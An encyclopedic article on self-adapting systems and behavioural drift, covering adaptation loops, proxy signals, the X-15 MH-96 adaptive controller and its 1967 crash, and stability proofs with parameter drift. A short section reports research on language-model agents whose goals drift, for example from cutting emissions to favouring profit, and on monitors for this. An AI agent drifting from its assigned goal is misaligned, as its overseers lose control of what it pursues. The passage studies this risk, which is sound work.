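# Self-healing and self-adapting systems: how they learn from their environment and drift from intended behaviour

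## What a self-healing or self-adapting system is, and what counts as drift

A self-adapting system is a machine or program that changes itself while in use, in response to what it measures. The change can be as small as adjusting one number in an autopilot or as large as rewriting the program's own code. A self-healing system is a self-adapting system that changes itself to recover from faults, for instance by restarting a crashed program or routing work away from a broken disk. Such systems are used in cloud services, telephone networks, factories and robots, and more recently in software agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their next action.

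Engineers build such systems because conditions change after release in ways nobody can list beforehand, and because people are often too slow or too expensive to make every adjustment by hand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* that the change can arise in the environment, the system itself or its goals. But a system that can improve its behaviour can also undergo behavioural drift, a gradual departure from its intended behaviour. Intended behaviour is what the system's designers and users require of it, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

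### From autopilots to data centres

Work on adaptive controllers goes back to the 1950s, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the motive to autopilots. An aircraft answers the same movement of its control surfaces differently in thick air and in thin air, so one fixed set of autopilot numbers does not suit a whole flight. Late in that decade Whitaker and colleagues proposed a remedy that became known as the MIT rule. The designer supplies a reference model, a calculation of how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's command. The controller measures the error *e*, the gap between the real response and the model's, and keeps adjusting a control parameter θ in whichever direction makes the squared error smaller. In its textbook form the rule reads

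dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

where γ sets the pace of adjustment. Nothing in the formula refers to safe flight. It makes one measured number small, and the designer hopes that safe flight follows.

Engineers flew a self-adjusting controller on the X-15 rocket plane well before theorists had full stability proofs for the main families of digital adaptive controllers. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), those proofs arrived only at the end of the 1970s, and they hold under ideal conditions.

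The same idea reached computing under another name. In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto which argued that software had become too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. Paul Horn, the company's head of research, had proposed a way out in a speech that March and had called it autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Administrators would state high-level objectives and the machines would manage the rest. Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, set out the programme and its four aims:

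- Self-configuration: new components install and connect themselves according to stated policies, and the rest of the system adjusts to them.
- Self-optimisation: the system keeps tuning its own parameters, of which a large database could have hundreds.
- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs localised faults in software and hardware.
- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from part to part, and uses early warnings to head them off.

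One illustration of self-healing is an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five new modules. Minutes later, its automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the fault. It sends a report to a human programmer, who fixes the module. If a patch already existed, the system would install and retest it without the programmer.

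### The loop, step by step

Kephart and Chess described each self-managing component as having two parts. Researchers now usually call these the managed system, which does the work for users, and the managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system. The managing system runs a repeated cycle called the adaptation loop. The standard description of this loop is MAPE-K, named after its four functions (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) and the knowledge they share.

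Suppose an online shop runs on ten rented servers and aims to load the average page within 300 milliseconds. At noon a newspaper mentions the shop, and traffic triples.

1. Monitor. Every few seconds the loop collects response times, the number of requests and the processor load of each server.
2. Analyse. The loop compares the average response time over the last minute with the target. Averaging keeps it from reacting to a single slow page. The figure stands at 450 milliseconds and is rising, so a change is due.
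3. Plan. The loop compares its options: five more servers, ten more, or a plainer page without product recommendations. Each has a cost and a delay. It selects ten more servers.
4. Execute. The loop rents and starts the servers, and adds them to the list of the load balancer, the component that spreads visitors across machines.
5. Knowledge. A shared store holds the 300-millisecond target, the ceiling of forty servers that the owner will pay for, an estimate of how many visitors one server can handle, and a record of past changes.

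Then the cycle starts again. New servers may need two minutes to start, and if the loop's knowledge leaves out this delay, it will detect slow pages, treat the first order as too small, and order ten more. In *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, a survey by Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), one practitioner complained that automatic scaling is "often too slow or triggered too late". Real rules can also be much cruder than the shop's. Another respondent's program adds machines if any jobs are waiting in the queue and removes machines if it is empty.

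If the owner switched the loop off, the shop would keep selling but stop adjusting. The separation between shop and loop matters most when something breaks. A false reading can cause the loop to remove healthy web servers, and an engineer who inspects only the servers will find nothing wrong.

### Prepared options, learned behaviour, and the parts that can change

The shop's loop picks from options that its designers prepared. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, calls each possible new configuration an adaptation option and says the main difficulty is choosing one that balances several concerns, such as availability, cost and risk. The set of options may be very large, but the designers can describe it in advance.

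Other systems work out new behaviour from experience. *Certifying for the Unexpected*, Rushby's slides on adaptive aircraft control, describes a range from controllers that tune parameters within a fixed model, for instance to suit one particular airplane, to neural networks that learn without a model. Learning that continues while the system is in use is called online learning. Many products avoid it and are instead locked, which means their makers train them first and then freeze them, so that they change only through a deliberate update.

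It also matters which part of the system the loop can reach. Roughly in order of how much a change can alter:

- Settings: a number such as the count of servers, a time limit or the θ of the MIT rule.
- Structure: which components run and how they connect, as when a system swaps a failed sensor for a spare.
- Learned weights: the numbers inside a trained model, often billions of them, which no engineer can read as instructions.
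- Memory: notes or records that an agent stores and reads back before a later task, while its weights stay the same.
- Code: the program itself, which can include the code of the adaptation loop.

The order is only approximate, since one wrong setting can bring down a data centre while a rewritten line of code may have no effect. But an engineer can compare settings before and after a change, which nobody can usefully do with a billion weights.

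### Three ways to depart from what was intended

People use "drift" for several different things, and the remedies differ, so it is worth keeping them apart.

In an environment change, the system's surroundings change and the system does not adapt to them. For example, a fraud filter that learned last year's scams misses this year's, even though it works exactly as it did on the day of release. Machine-learning engineers often call this data drift or concept drift, although the data drifts rather than the system. The usual fix is more adaptation.

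In the next case, the goal stays fixed but the loop's own changes move behaviour away from it, so more adaptation makes things worse. For example, a service keeps raising the number of times it retries failed calls. Each increase rescues some calls, but eventually the retries overload the service. In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this pattern in organisations, where people under pressure to save money and effort make a series of locally sensible adjustments that bring them close to an accident.

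Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, turned the retry example into something measurable. Let *F* be the number of first attempts in a ten-second window and *R* the number of repeats. The retry fraction is r = R/(F + R), the operators set a limit ρ on it, and the safety margin is m = ρ − r. Any change in the margin then splits in two:

Δm = Δρ − Δr

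Δr is a change in behaviour, and Δρ is a change in the rules. In recorded runs of a demonstration web application with faults scripted by the experimenter, 667 calls succeeded on the third attempt after two failures, so retrying did help those calls. Two of the runs reached the same state, with 100 first attempts and 20 repeats, a retry fraction of 16.67% under a limit of 50%. The fraction had just fallen to that value in one run and had just risen to it in the other, so an alarm that checks only the current value cannot tell recovery from drift. Cutting the limit to 20% then reduced the margin from 33.33 percentage points to 3.33 without changing the software's behaviour. The limits in these tests were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing them leads to a failure that users would notice. Still, the method shows that evidence of drift has to include past values as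 well as the current one, and a record of who changed the limits.

Goal drift occurs when the objective a system pursues moves away from the one it was given. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might come to favour profit after many steps under commercial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests language-model agents for this kind of shift. The online shop's loop can hardly drift in this way, because its goal is a number in the knowledge store that stays at 300 milliseconds until someone edits it. Goal drift requires a system whose working goal is among the things that can change, whether in learned weights, in memory, or in the long task record that an agent reads at each step. The goal of such a system isn't written in any single line, so observers have to infer it from behaviour.

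### How a successful change can still be drift

The shop's owner wants satisfied customers who buy things. The loop cannot measure that, so it adapts to average response time, which is a proxy signal, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner wants. Suppose a database fault makes half of all requests fail. The error page comes back in 10 milliseconds, and the pages that still work take 400. The average is 205 milliseconds, comfortably within the target, so the loop shuts down some servers as surplus.

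A system can drift without a fault. Mahdavi Hezavehi points out that an adaptation usually serves one goal, such as availability, and may slightly harm others, such as cost or speed, and that these harms add up until the system has moved well away from its wider goals. Respondents to the survey by Weyns and colleagues described similar problems. One had lost control of a system's size, and therefore of the total cost agreed with the customer. Another warned that "a sequence of perfectly acceptable self-adaptive automatic actions" can cause an outage worse than the original problem.

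Kephart and Chess foresaw part of this in 2003. They expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any error people make in specifying goals. They added that such an error would be very hard to trace and correct because a policy acts on the system indirectly. They proposed helping people state goals correctly and making systems behave reasonably when people have not. The second proposal requires a notion of acceptable behaviour that is independent of the stated goal, because a faulty goal does not supply one.

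There is no agreed test for drift in agents that set their own intermediate goals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts acceptable adaptation, where an agent reorders its priorities in response to new intelligence, with goal drift, where it optimises for a wrong reading of its commander's intent. Both look like an agent changing its subgoals. Researchers have proposed indices of goal drift and monitors for it, but these are early and none is standard. Because drift is a departure from intended behaviour, a vague intention makes it unclear whether an agent has drifted.

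### Why checking before release falls short

Verification means checking a system against stated requirements, and in most engineering it happens before release. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, explains that civil aviation assumes a system's correct behaviour must be completely specified and verified before operation. Adaptation makes both specification and verification harder. Designers make a system adaptive because they cannot foresee every condition, so they cannot completely specify the right response to each. The system may also change after testing, and run with settings, parts or weights that did not exist when it was tested.

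How serious this problem is depends on what can change. The online shop has forty possible server counts and two versions of its page, which makes eighty configurations, and a tester can try every one. But if each move can lead to any of the eighty, ten moves in a row allow about 10¹⁹ different histories, which is too many to test, and some faults, like the double order of servers, appear only in the history. With online learning, the tester no longer has even a complete list of configurations.

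Several adapting systems that interact pose a harder problem than one alone. Kephart and Chess observed that most machine learning theory at the time assumed one learner in a fairly steady environment. When the environment consists of other learners, each changes in response to the others. There is no guarantee that they will settle, and experiments had already produced instabilities. Kephart and Chess also thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as the real one, and suggested running a new component alongside an older, trusted one that does the same job.

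That suggestion points towards runtime verification, which checks the running system, or an up-to-date model of it, against stated requirements. Ali, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, argue that traditional methods are often inadequate for highly dynamic robots and that engineers need fresh assurance after each adaptation. They cite MAPLE-K, which extends the loop with a check on whether an adaptation is legitimate. A runtime check is of little use unless something can act on a bad result, so designers often pair it with a fallback, a simpler and trusted component that takes over. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, describes an aircraft design in which an untrusted controller flies the plane within set limits and a certified controller takes over when the plane reaches them.

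With runtime verification, not all checking has to happen before the system runs, but a specification is still needed. A monitor on average response time would not have flagged the shop with the broken database, whereas one on the share of error pages would have, if somebody had thought to write it. Ali and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem that some robots' requirements have to change during use, so the monitor needs updating along with the robot.

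### How industry uses and trusts it

Weyns and colleagues give the fullest account of ordinary practice. Between November 2020 and July 2022 they invited 355 practitioners in 21 countries to take part in a survey. Of the 184 who answered, 100 had worked with a self-adaptive system. This shows that such systems were in use outside the laboratory, but the 54% is not an estimate of how common they are, because the researchers sent the invitations through their own networks.

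Most of what these 100 people described was modest. Automatic scaling of computing resources came up 33 times and automatic tuning 28 times. Only 19 people called most of their solutions fully automated, while 31 said semi-automated, 47 said a mixture, and one wrote in "fully-automated till first incident."

Asked how they came to trust these systems, survey respondents mentioned extensive testing 58 times, monitoring and alerts during operation 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. Verification, a major subject of academic research on self-adaptation, came up three times. Practitioners seem to rely on testing before release, which the previous arguments suggest is incomplete, and to compensate by watching the systems in operation. Of 100 respondents, 52 said they faced risks at least sometimes when engineering such systems. Trustworthiness was the most common theme among the problems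 practitioners wanted researchers to help with, with 20 mentions.

The survey closed before companies began deploying many language-model agents. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) still describes the evidence on their adoption as limited. Earlier studies report barriers that include missing governance, the continuing need for human oversight, and non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs.

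## The X-15's self-adjusting flight control, 1961 to 1967

The X-15 already relied on both tests beforehand and people watching during operation, the combination that practitioners described in the survey by Weyns and colleagues. NASA and the US Air Force flew this rocket-powered research plane 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, the pilot fired the rocket and coasted over the top of a steep arc, and the plane then glided down to land. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes from release. Two of the three X-15s had stabilising electronics whose strength the pilot selected by hand. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell system that adjusted its own strength in flight.

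The MH-96 flew 65 times. On the last of these flights, on 15 November 1967, the plane broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. How far the adaptation was to blame is still disputed.

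### Why one gain does not suit a whole flight

A stabilising system measures how fast the aircraft is rotating, compares this with the rate the pilot wants, and moves a control surface to reduce the difference, called the error. Gain sets how far the surface moves for a given error. On the X-15, engineers stated it in degrees of tail movement per degree per second of rotation. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 4 degrees per second moves the tail by 2 degrees.

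How much those 2 degrees achieve depends on the air. The force on the tail is proportional to the dynamic pressure

q = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v the speed. On the X-15-3's flights, q ran from practically zero at the top of the arc to 1,889 pounds per square foot, or about 90,000 newtons per square metre. In near vacuum the tail does almost nothing at any setting, and the pilot needs small rockets to turn the plane. In thin air a low gain leaves the plane swinging about. In dense air a high gain is dangerous, because the tail pushes hard and the hydraulics act with a slight delay. The correction arrives when the nose is already swinging back, and adds to the swing.

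Each flight condition has a critical gain, at which an oscillation stays the same size. Oscillations die away at lower gains and grow at higher ones. Stability depends roughly on the gain multiplied by the tail's effectiveness, so if the tail becomes ten times as effective during re-entry, the critical gain falls to about a tenth.

Most supersonic aircraft of the time set their gain from a prepared schedule, according to measured air data. Gregory, in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*, an Air Force paper from about 1960, explained why this method would not suit the next generation. To write the schedule, engineers needed accurate aerodynamic data for every flight condition. They then had to confirm it in flight tests, and test again if the shape of the tail changed. The Dyna-Soar, a glider the Air Force planned to launch by rocket, would also pass through regions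 where no instrument could supply air data. From 1956 the Air Force therefore looked for autopilots that would set their gain by measuring their own performance. The X-15 was a severe test because its dynamic pressure on re-entry changed faster, and over a wider range, than the Dyna-Soar's would.

### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The system began with a reference model, as the MIT rule does. When Adams moved the stick, a small circuit turned the movement into a desired rate of rotation that built up smoothly. For pitch (nose up or down) the circuit behaved as

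0.5 · dq_m/dt + q_m = q_c

where q_c is the rate the pilot has commanded and q_m the rate the plane ought to have at that moment. (These are rates of rotation, not the dynamic pressure above.) After a sudden command, the desired rate covers about 63% of the distance in half a second. For roll the constant was a third of a second.

Gyroscopes measured the actual rate q, and the difference e = q_m − q was the error signal. An amplifier multiplied the error by the variable gain K, and the result drove the servos that moved the tail. If K is large, even a slight error produces a strong correction, and the plane behaves almost exactly like the model. So the designers wanted K as high as flight conditions allowed at every moment. They could not calculate that value in advance, so they had the system find it by trial and error.

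As K rises towards the critical value, some part of the loop has to start oscillating first. Filters made sure that this was the hydraulic servo, and that its frequency was higher than that of the plane's natural swaying but lower than that of its structural vibrations. Engineers call this kind of steady, self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. In an earlier version of the system, on an F-101 fighter, the limit cycle ran at 4 cycles per second, and pilots could not feel it.

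The part that changed K was the gain changer. It passed the servo signal through a filter that admitted only frequencies near that of the limit cycle, measured the size of what came through, and subtracted a preset value. In the notation of Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a reconstruction from 2008,

y = |G_f δ_ad| − k_set

where δ_ad is the controller's output, G_f the filter and k_set the preset size. When y is positive, the oscillation is too large and the gain goes down. When y is negative, the gain goes up. The adjustment never stops, so the system spends the flight feeling for the edge of instability and backing off.

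In the adaptation loop, the gain changer is the managing system, and it can change one number for each axis of rotation. It responds only to the oscillation and ignores the size of the model error, so it does not follow the MIT rule. The oscillation is a proxy for the distance between the present gain and the critical gain, which nobody could measure directly. This proxy signal was faint, and Gregory reported that on the F-101 the limit cycle was almost the same size as the background noise and could be distinguished only by its frequency. The gain also rose whenever there was no signal in the filter's band, whatever the reason.

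### What NASA learned in 65 flights

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961. After seven acceptance flights, it had met every requirement in its performance specification. Nine pilots then flew it on 58 more flights, reaching a maximum altitude of 354,200 feet. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives the fullest account of how it behaved.

The system achieved much of what had been promised. The plane responded in nearly the same way wherever there was enough air for the tail to work, and the designers had not needed exact aerodynamic data. In a simulator, engineers altered the plane's basic stability until a pilot could not have controlled it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96 near its critical gain. Pilots also flew the real plane with a distorted tail panel, and with experimental heat-shielding that made one half of the tail an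 inch thicker than the other. Neither change affected its handling.

The MH-96 helped most clearly during re-entry. The other two X-15s, which had conventional systems, usually re-entered the atmosphere still swinging from side to side and up and down. The swings quickened as the air thickened, and a badly timed correction could make them worse. The MH-96 operated at high gain in the thin air and removed most of the motion before the heavy loads began. An X-15 pilot wrote that the system left him time to cross-check his instruments and for "sightseeing". But in denser air, pilots rated the two kinds of system about equally. Damping varied with the conventional system, but never enough to bother a pilot.

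The system could also partly heal itself. It had two channels, and if one failed, the gain changer turned up the other. Ten electronic parts failed in the 65 flights. Two of the failures affected performance, and a pilot noticed one of those. Technicians found the other eight afterwards. This compensation made the system more reliable, but it also meant that a pilot could fly with a damaged system and have no sign of it. The steady response removed other cues. The plane no longer changed its attitude as it slowed, and during landing pilots had to push on the stick where they expected to pull, though NASA attributed this mainly to the stick commanding rates of rotation rather than to the adaptation.

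NASA also found that the gain was not near its critical value most of the time. It could be wrong in either direction:

- Too low. Sharp stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise all put energy into the filter's band, and the gain changer reduced the gain as if the loop were oscillating. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the controls so badly that the pilot switched to working the small rockets by hand.
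- Too high. The cables and linkages of the X-15 had a lot of play in them. Small servo movements vanished in this slack, so no oscillation developed and the gain drifted above the critical value. When a larger movement took up the slack, the controls shook.

The slack in the linkages mattered most on re-entry. The gain was at its maximum near the top of the arc, as it should be in near vacuum. It should have fallen as the air thickened and the tail became more effective, but the slack delayed the fall. Tests on a simulator with real flight hardware had shown the shaking before the first flight, and engineers had slowed the servos and made the gain drop faster. These changes eliminated the shaking that pilots could feel, but the gain still exceeded its critical value in flight.

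### How a large signal hid a small one

Electronics can pass only a limited range of signals, and anything beyond the limit comes out at the limit. Engineers call this saturation. In the MH-96, saturation could remove the oscillation that the gain changer depended on.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the circuit passes signals of up to 10 units in either direction, and the loop has begun to oscillate by 1 unit. With no other signal present, the oscillation passes unchanged, the filter detects it, and the gain falls. Now suppose a large, slow demand adds a steady 15 units. The input swings between 14 and 16, but the output stays at 10, so the filter receives no oscillation and the gain rises. If the gain doubles, the input swings between 28 and 32, which is further beyond the limit, and the filter still receives no oscillation.

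Once the signal comes back within the limits, the gain is far above critical and the loop is unstable. The oscillation grows until the tail surfaces reach a second, mechanical limit, their top speed of 26 degrees per second. At that speed the surfaces lag behind the controller's commands, and this lag sustains the oscillation.

NASA described this sequence from flight records. On two flights the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll, and one of these incidents began with a modest pitch command and some roll. The pitch gain was already at its maximum, so even a small command could saturate the circuits. Two features of the installation made the problem worse. The pilot's stick was still mechanically linked to the tail, so he could demand more than the electronics were built to handle. The same tail surfaces also controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch used up all their movement,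 none was left for roll.

The loop's own adjustments caused this departure from intended behaviour. Nobody altered the preset size of the oscillation, and no gain changer had to break. Under large signals, when the pilot most needed a margin of stability, the proxy no longer indicated the real margin.

### Flight 3-65, minute by minute

Adams was making his seventh X-15 flight. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists eight purposes for the flight, including measurements of the solar spectrum, a collector for micrometeorites and a moving probe on the wingtip. The probe had not been used on a high-altitude flight before, and managers had not required tests for those conditions because they did not class it as critical to flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later NASA reconstruction by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

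The B-52 released the plane at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor that drove the probe began to arc. The disturbance spread through the plane's electrical system and lasted until 10:33:53. All the data radioed to the ground became erratic. At 10:31:28 Adams reported that warning lights had come on for the flight computer and the instruments. He then switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, in which one needle had a different meaning. He also switched several readings to the inertial navigation system while the warning lights were still on.

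Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 the pilot rocked the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon. The plane banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At about 10:32:27 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, the stabilising functions of the MH-96. The controller told him he was on course. The control room had no heading display, so nobody there could see that the nose was turning away from the flight path.

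The plane passed the top of its arc shortly before 10:33, at 266,000 feet, with the nose about 15 degrees off heading. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets with a stick on his left. Procedure required him to disengage the MH-96 at this point, but the evidence suggests he forgot. His stick movements fitted the display's normal mode better than the precision mode he had selected. According to the aviation-history account *The Crash of the X-15A-3*, he responded to a roll cue with yaw, turning the nose to the side. At 10:33:25, when the plane was already turning toward sideways flight, the ground controller told him he was "a little bit high" but in good shape.

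At 10:33:39 Adams said that the controls felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. Nobody had worked out how to recover an X-15 from a spin at such speeds, but at 10:34:30, after three turns, the plane came out of it through some mixture of Adams's skill and its own stability. It was upside down at about 118,000 feet and diving at 45 degrees, with enough height for Adams to roll upright and pull out.

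Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed. The air was rapidly getting denser, so each swing put more load on the structure. The plane broke up near 65,000 feet at 10:34:54, after 17 seconds of oscillation and less than five minutes of flight.

### The dispute over cause

The accident board reported within about two months. According to *The Crash of the X-15A-3*, the board concluded that Adams let the plane turn off its heading because the electrical disturbance distracted him, he misread the display, and he may have had vertigo. Film from a cockpit camera, which searchers found in the desert, supported the first part of this conclusion by showing working instruments and a pilot who seemed unaware of how far he had turned. The board's main recommendations were a heading display in the control room and medical screening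 of pilots for vertigo. These address the spin but would not have stopped the oscillation that followed the recovery.

NASA reviewed the accident again in 2014, while it was flight-testing adaptive control for a new launch rocket. This review put more weight on equipment and on the people on the ground. Barshi and colleagues conclude that arcing in untested equipment started the accident, that Adams had no reliable control during the arcing, and that controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of trouble. They found no evidence that disorientation had impaired him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They also conclude that the MH-96 induced the oscillations that produced the destructive loads, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented them. In its own summary, NASA (2015) says more cautiously that the control system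 "contributed" to the accident and that an electrical anomaly was the initiating event.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the plane and the MH-96, representing the arcing as a sudden loss of 80% of the effectiveness of one tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated plane drifted off heading by about 15 degrees, left its path near the top of the arc, spun, and developed a limit cycle. Dydek's earlier thesis on the same model, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), had shown oscillations that kept the gain changer from adjusting the gain correctly. The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a mathematical proof of stability (see the next section), and the simulated plane completed the flight with the same fault.

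The simulation supports the view that the MH-96 could fail badly after a sudden change in the plane, and that a better design could cope with at least one such change. It does not establish what happened in 1967. The team worked from a transcript of the radio traffic, without flight recordings, and chose the 80% loss as a plausible effect of the arcing. Their simulated plane did not rock its wings too far and never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams recovered and then met the fatal oscillation. The simulation also replaced the pilot with a formula that steered back towards the planned path, so it cannot test the board's explanation. The new controller used the plane's angles to the airflow, which the X-15 could not measure reliably at high altitude, according to NASA's 1971 account. The 2008 paper's claim that all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe with a modern controller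 therefore goes well beyond the experiment. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later version, describes how controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash, where the first version has "led".

*Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65-97 Divergent Limit-Cycle Oscillation* (*Journal of Aircraft*, 2017) examines the common belief that the adaptive component was to blame. There is reason to question that belief, because the X-15 could oscillate without an adaptive loop. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported that the aircraft's ordinary stabilising system also had limit cycles, mainly in roll, at high dynamic pressure and high gain. Slow actuators, slack linkages and a tail that served two axes would have caused trouble for any high-gain controller.

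Still, the gain changer set the high gain in the X-15-3's dive, whereas the pilot chose the gain on the other two planes. NASA's 1971 account lists the X-15-3's last flight as a case of the same saturation problem, which occurred immediately after the spin. The arcing, the displays and the missing heading information explain the spin, so on the evidence here the adaptation did not cause it. But the adaptation probably helped turn a recoverable dive into a break-up. The strongest evidence for this is that the plane had come out of the spin before the oscillation began.

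As a fallback, the plane also had fixed-gain channels that ran in parallel with the adaptive ones and were strong enough for an emergency. A switch on the panel would have shut the adaptive part off, but the system did not do this automatically when the oscillation persisted. That was left to Adams, who was upside down under violent loads and had 17 seconds, or to controllers, who could not see which way the plane was pointing.

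## Flight controllers that learn, and the effort to certify them

The MH-96 searched for its gain by trial and error, and nobody had proved that the search would stay safe. Later adaptive controllers came with such proofs. NASA and others flew several of these controllers on research aircraft, hoping to use them in emergencies that designers cannot list in advance, such as a jammed control surface or a damaged wing. Yet *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) reported that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace, partly because the proofs rely on simplified models of aircraft.

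### What a stability proof shows

Many of these controllers use model reference adaptive control, in which an update law, such as the MIT rule, adjusts the controller until the aircraft responds like a reference model. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), call this direct adaptive control, because the error between the two responses directly changes the controller's parameters. In indirect adaptive control, the system first estimates the aircraft's characteristics and then calculates the controller's parameters from them.

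The MIT rule reduces the error at each moment, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft and the update law will be stable together. Theorists therefore chose a quantity that behaves like energy, called a Lyapunov function after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and then looked for an update law that never lets it increase. Similarly, a ball rolling in a bowl with friction cannot climb out because its energy only falls.

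An invented example, with a single number to adjust, shows how such a proof works. Let x be the aircraft's deviation from the rate of rotation the reference model asks for. Left alone, the deviation grows at a rate a, which the designer does not know. The controller pushes back with u = −kx and raises its gain k whenever there is any deviation:

x′ = ax + u, k′ = gx²

The prime means rate of change, and g sets the pace of learning. For the Lyapunov function, take

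V = ½x² + (k − k*)²/(2g)

where k* is any fixed number larger than a. Its rate of change works out at V′ = −(k* − a)x², which is never positive. So V cannot grow, x and k both stay within bounds, and a further short argument shows that x goes to zero. The designer never needed to know a. Nor does the controller discover it, since k simply stops at some value high enough to do the job.

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, describes several limits of this kind of proof. Such a proof shows that the aircraft will eventually settle but not how soon, and a controller that learns too slowly is no help in an emergency. It does not measure how close the system is to instability. It also depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Jacklin writes that if damage changes the values in that model, nothing can be said about stability. This is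 slightly too strong for the example, whose proof holds for any constant a. But the proof does require the equation to keep its form, and real aircraft depart from that form even when undamaged.

### How a steady push defeats the proof

Suppose a constant disturbance d, such as a slight imbalance, also pushes on the aircraft:

x′ = ax + u + d

If a, g and d are all 1, k starts at 1 and k* = 2, the initial rate of change of V is −x² + x. This is positive whenever the deviation x is between 0 and 1, so the "energy" V can now grow while the aircraft is flying well.

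After the first few seconds, the push and the correction nearly balance, so x ≈ 1/(k − a). The gain then rises at the rate 1/(k − a)², which gives k − a ≈ (3t)^(1/3), where t is the time in seconds.

| Time | k − a | Deviation x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 s | 6.7 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 s | 14.4 | 0.07 |

The deviation keeps shrinking, but the gain never stops growing, which engineers call parameter drift. The controller's output u doesn't reveal the drift because it stays close to −1 throughout. Nguyen's slides show the same combination of a bounded disturbance, a bounded control signal and an unbounded parameter.

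So far the high gain does no harm, because the equation assumes that the control surface moves instantly. Now add two small lags of 0.1 seconds each between the controller and the aircraft, one for the actuator's valve, say, and one for its piston. The loop's free motions have the form e^(st), where s solves

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − a) = 0

These motions die away only while 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(k − a), which means k − a must be below 15.2. The drifting gain passes that value after about 15.2³/3 seconds, or 1,170 seconds, which is nearly twenty minutes. Until then the controller becomes steadily more accurate, and the deviation falls to 0.066. Then the aircraft begins to oscillate about 1.4 times a second, and the swings grow. Because x² is never negative, the update law raises the gain further with every swing, which makes the oscillation worse.

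In this case, behaviour can drift without a fault, a change of goal or any change in the environment after the start. The deviation, which serves as the proxy signal, improves until failure.

### What Rohrs and colleagues showed

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues found this weakness in the whole family of algorithms that theorists had just proved stable (*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, 1983). The proofs assumed that the designer knew the aircraft's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between a command and its effect. Rohrs and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because a real machine always has fast behaviour that its model omits, such as the lag in a valve or the bending of a wing. They thought that trying to model all of it was futile. Designers also cannot isolate a machine from small disturbances, such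 as the 60-hertz hum of American mains electricity.

Their argument starts from a step common to all these update laws, which multiply the error by a measured signal and add up the result over time. If the error and the signal both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, the product does not average to zero. A sine wave multiplied by itself is never negative and averages one half, so the sum climbs for as long as the oscillation lasts, and the controller's gain can climb with it. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this part of the controller has infinite gain, meaning that its output can exceed any fixed multiple of its input.

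An oscillation can enter both signals by two routes. A pilot's command may contain a frequency at which the real aircraft cannot follow the model, or a disturbance may enter the measured output, which the controller uses to calculate both the signal and the error. Rohrs and colleagues found the second route "most disconcerting" because a disturbance at any frequency is dangerous, even a constant one, as in the example above. Once the gain is high enough, the lags omitted from the model make the correction push in the wrong direction.

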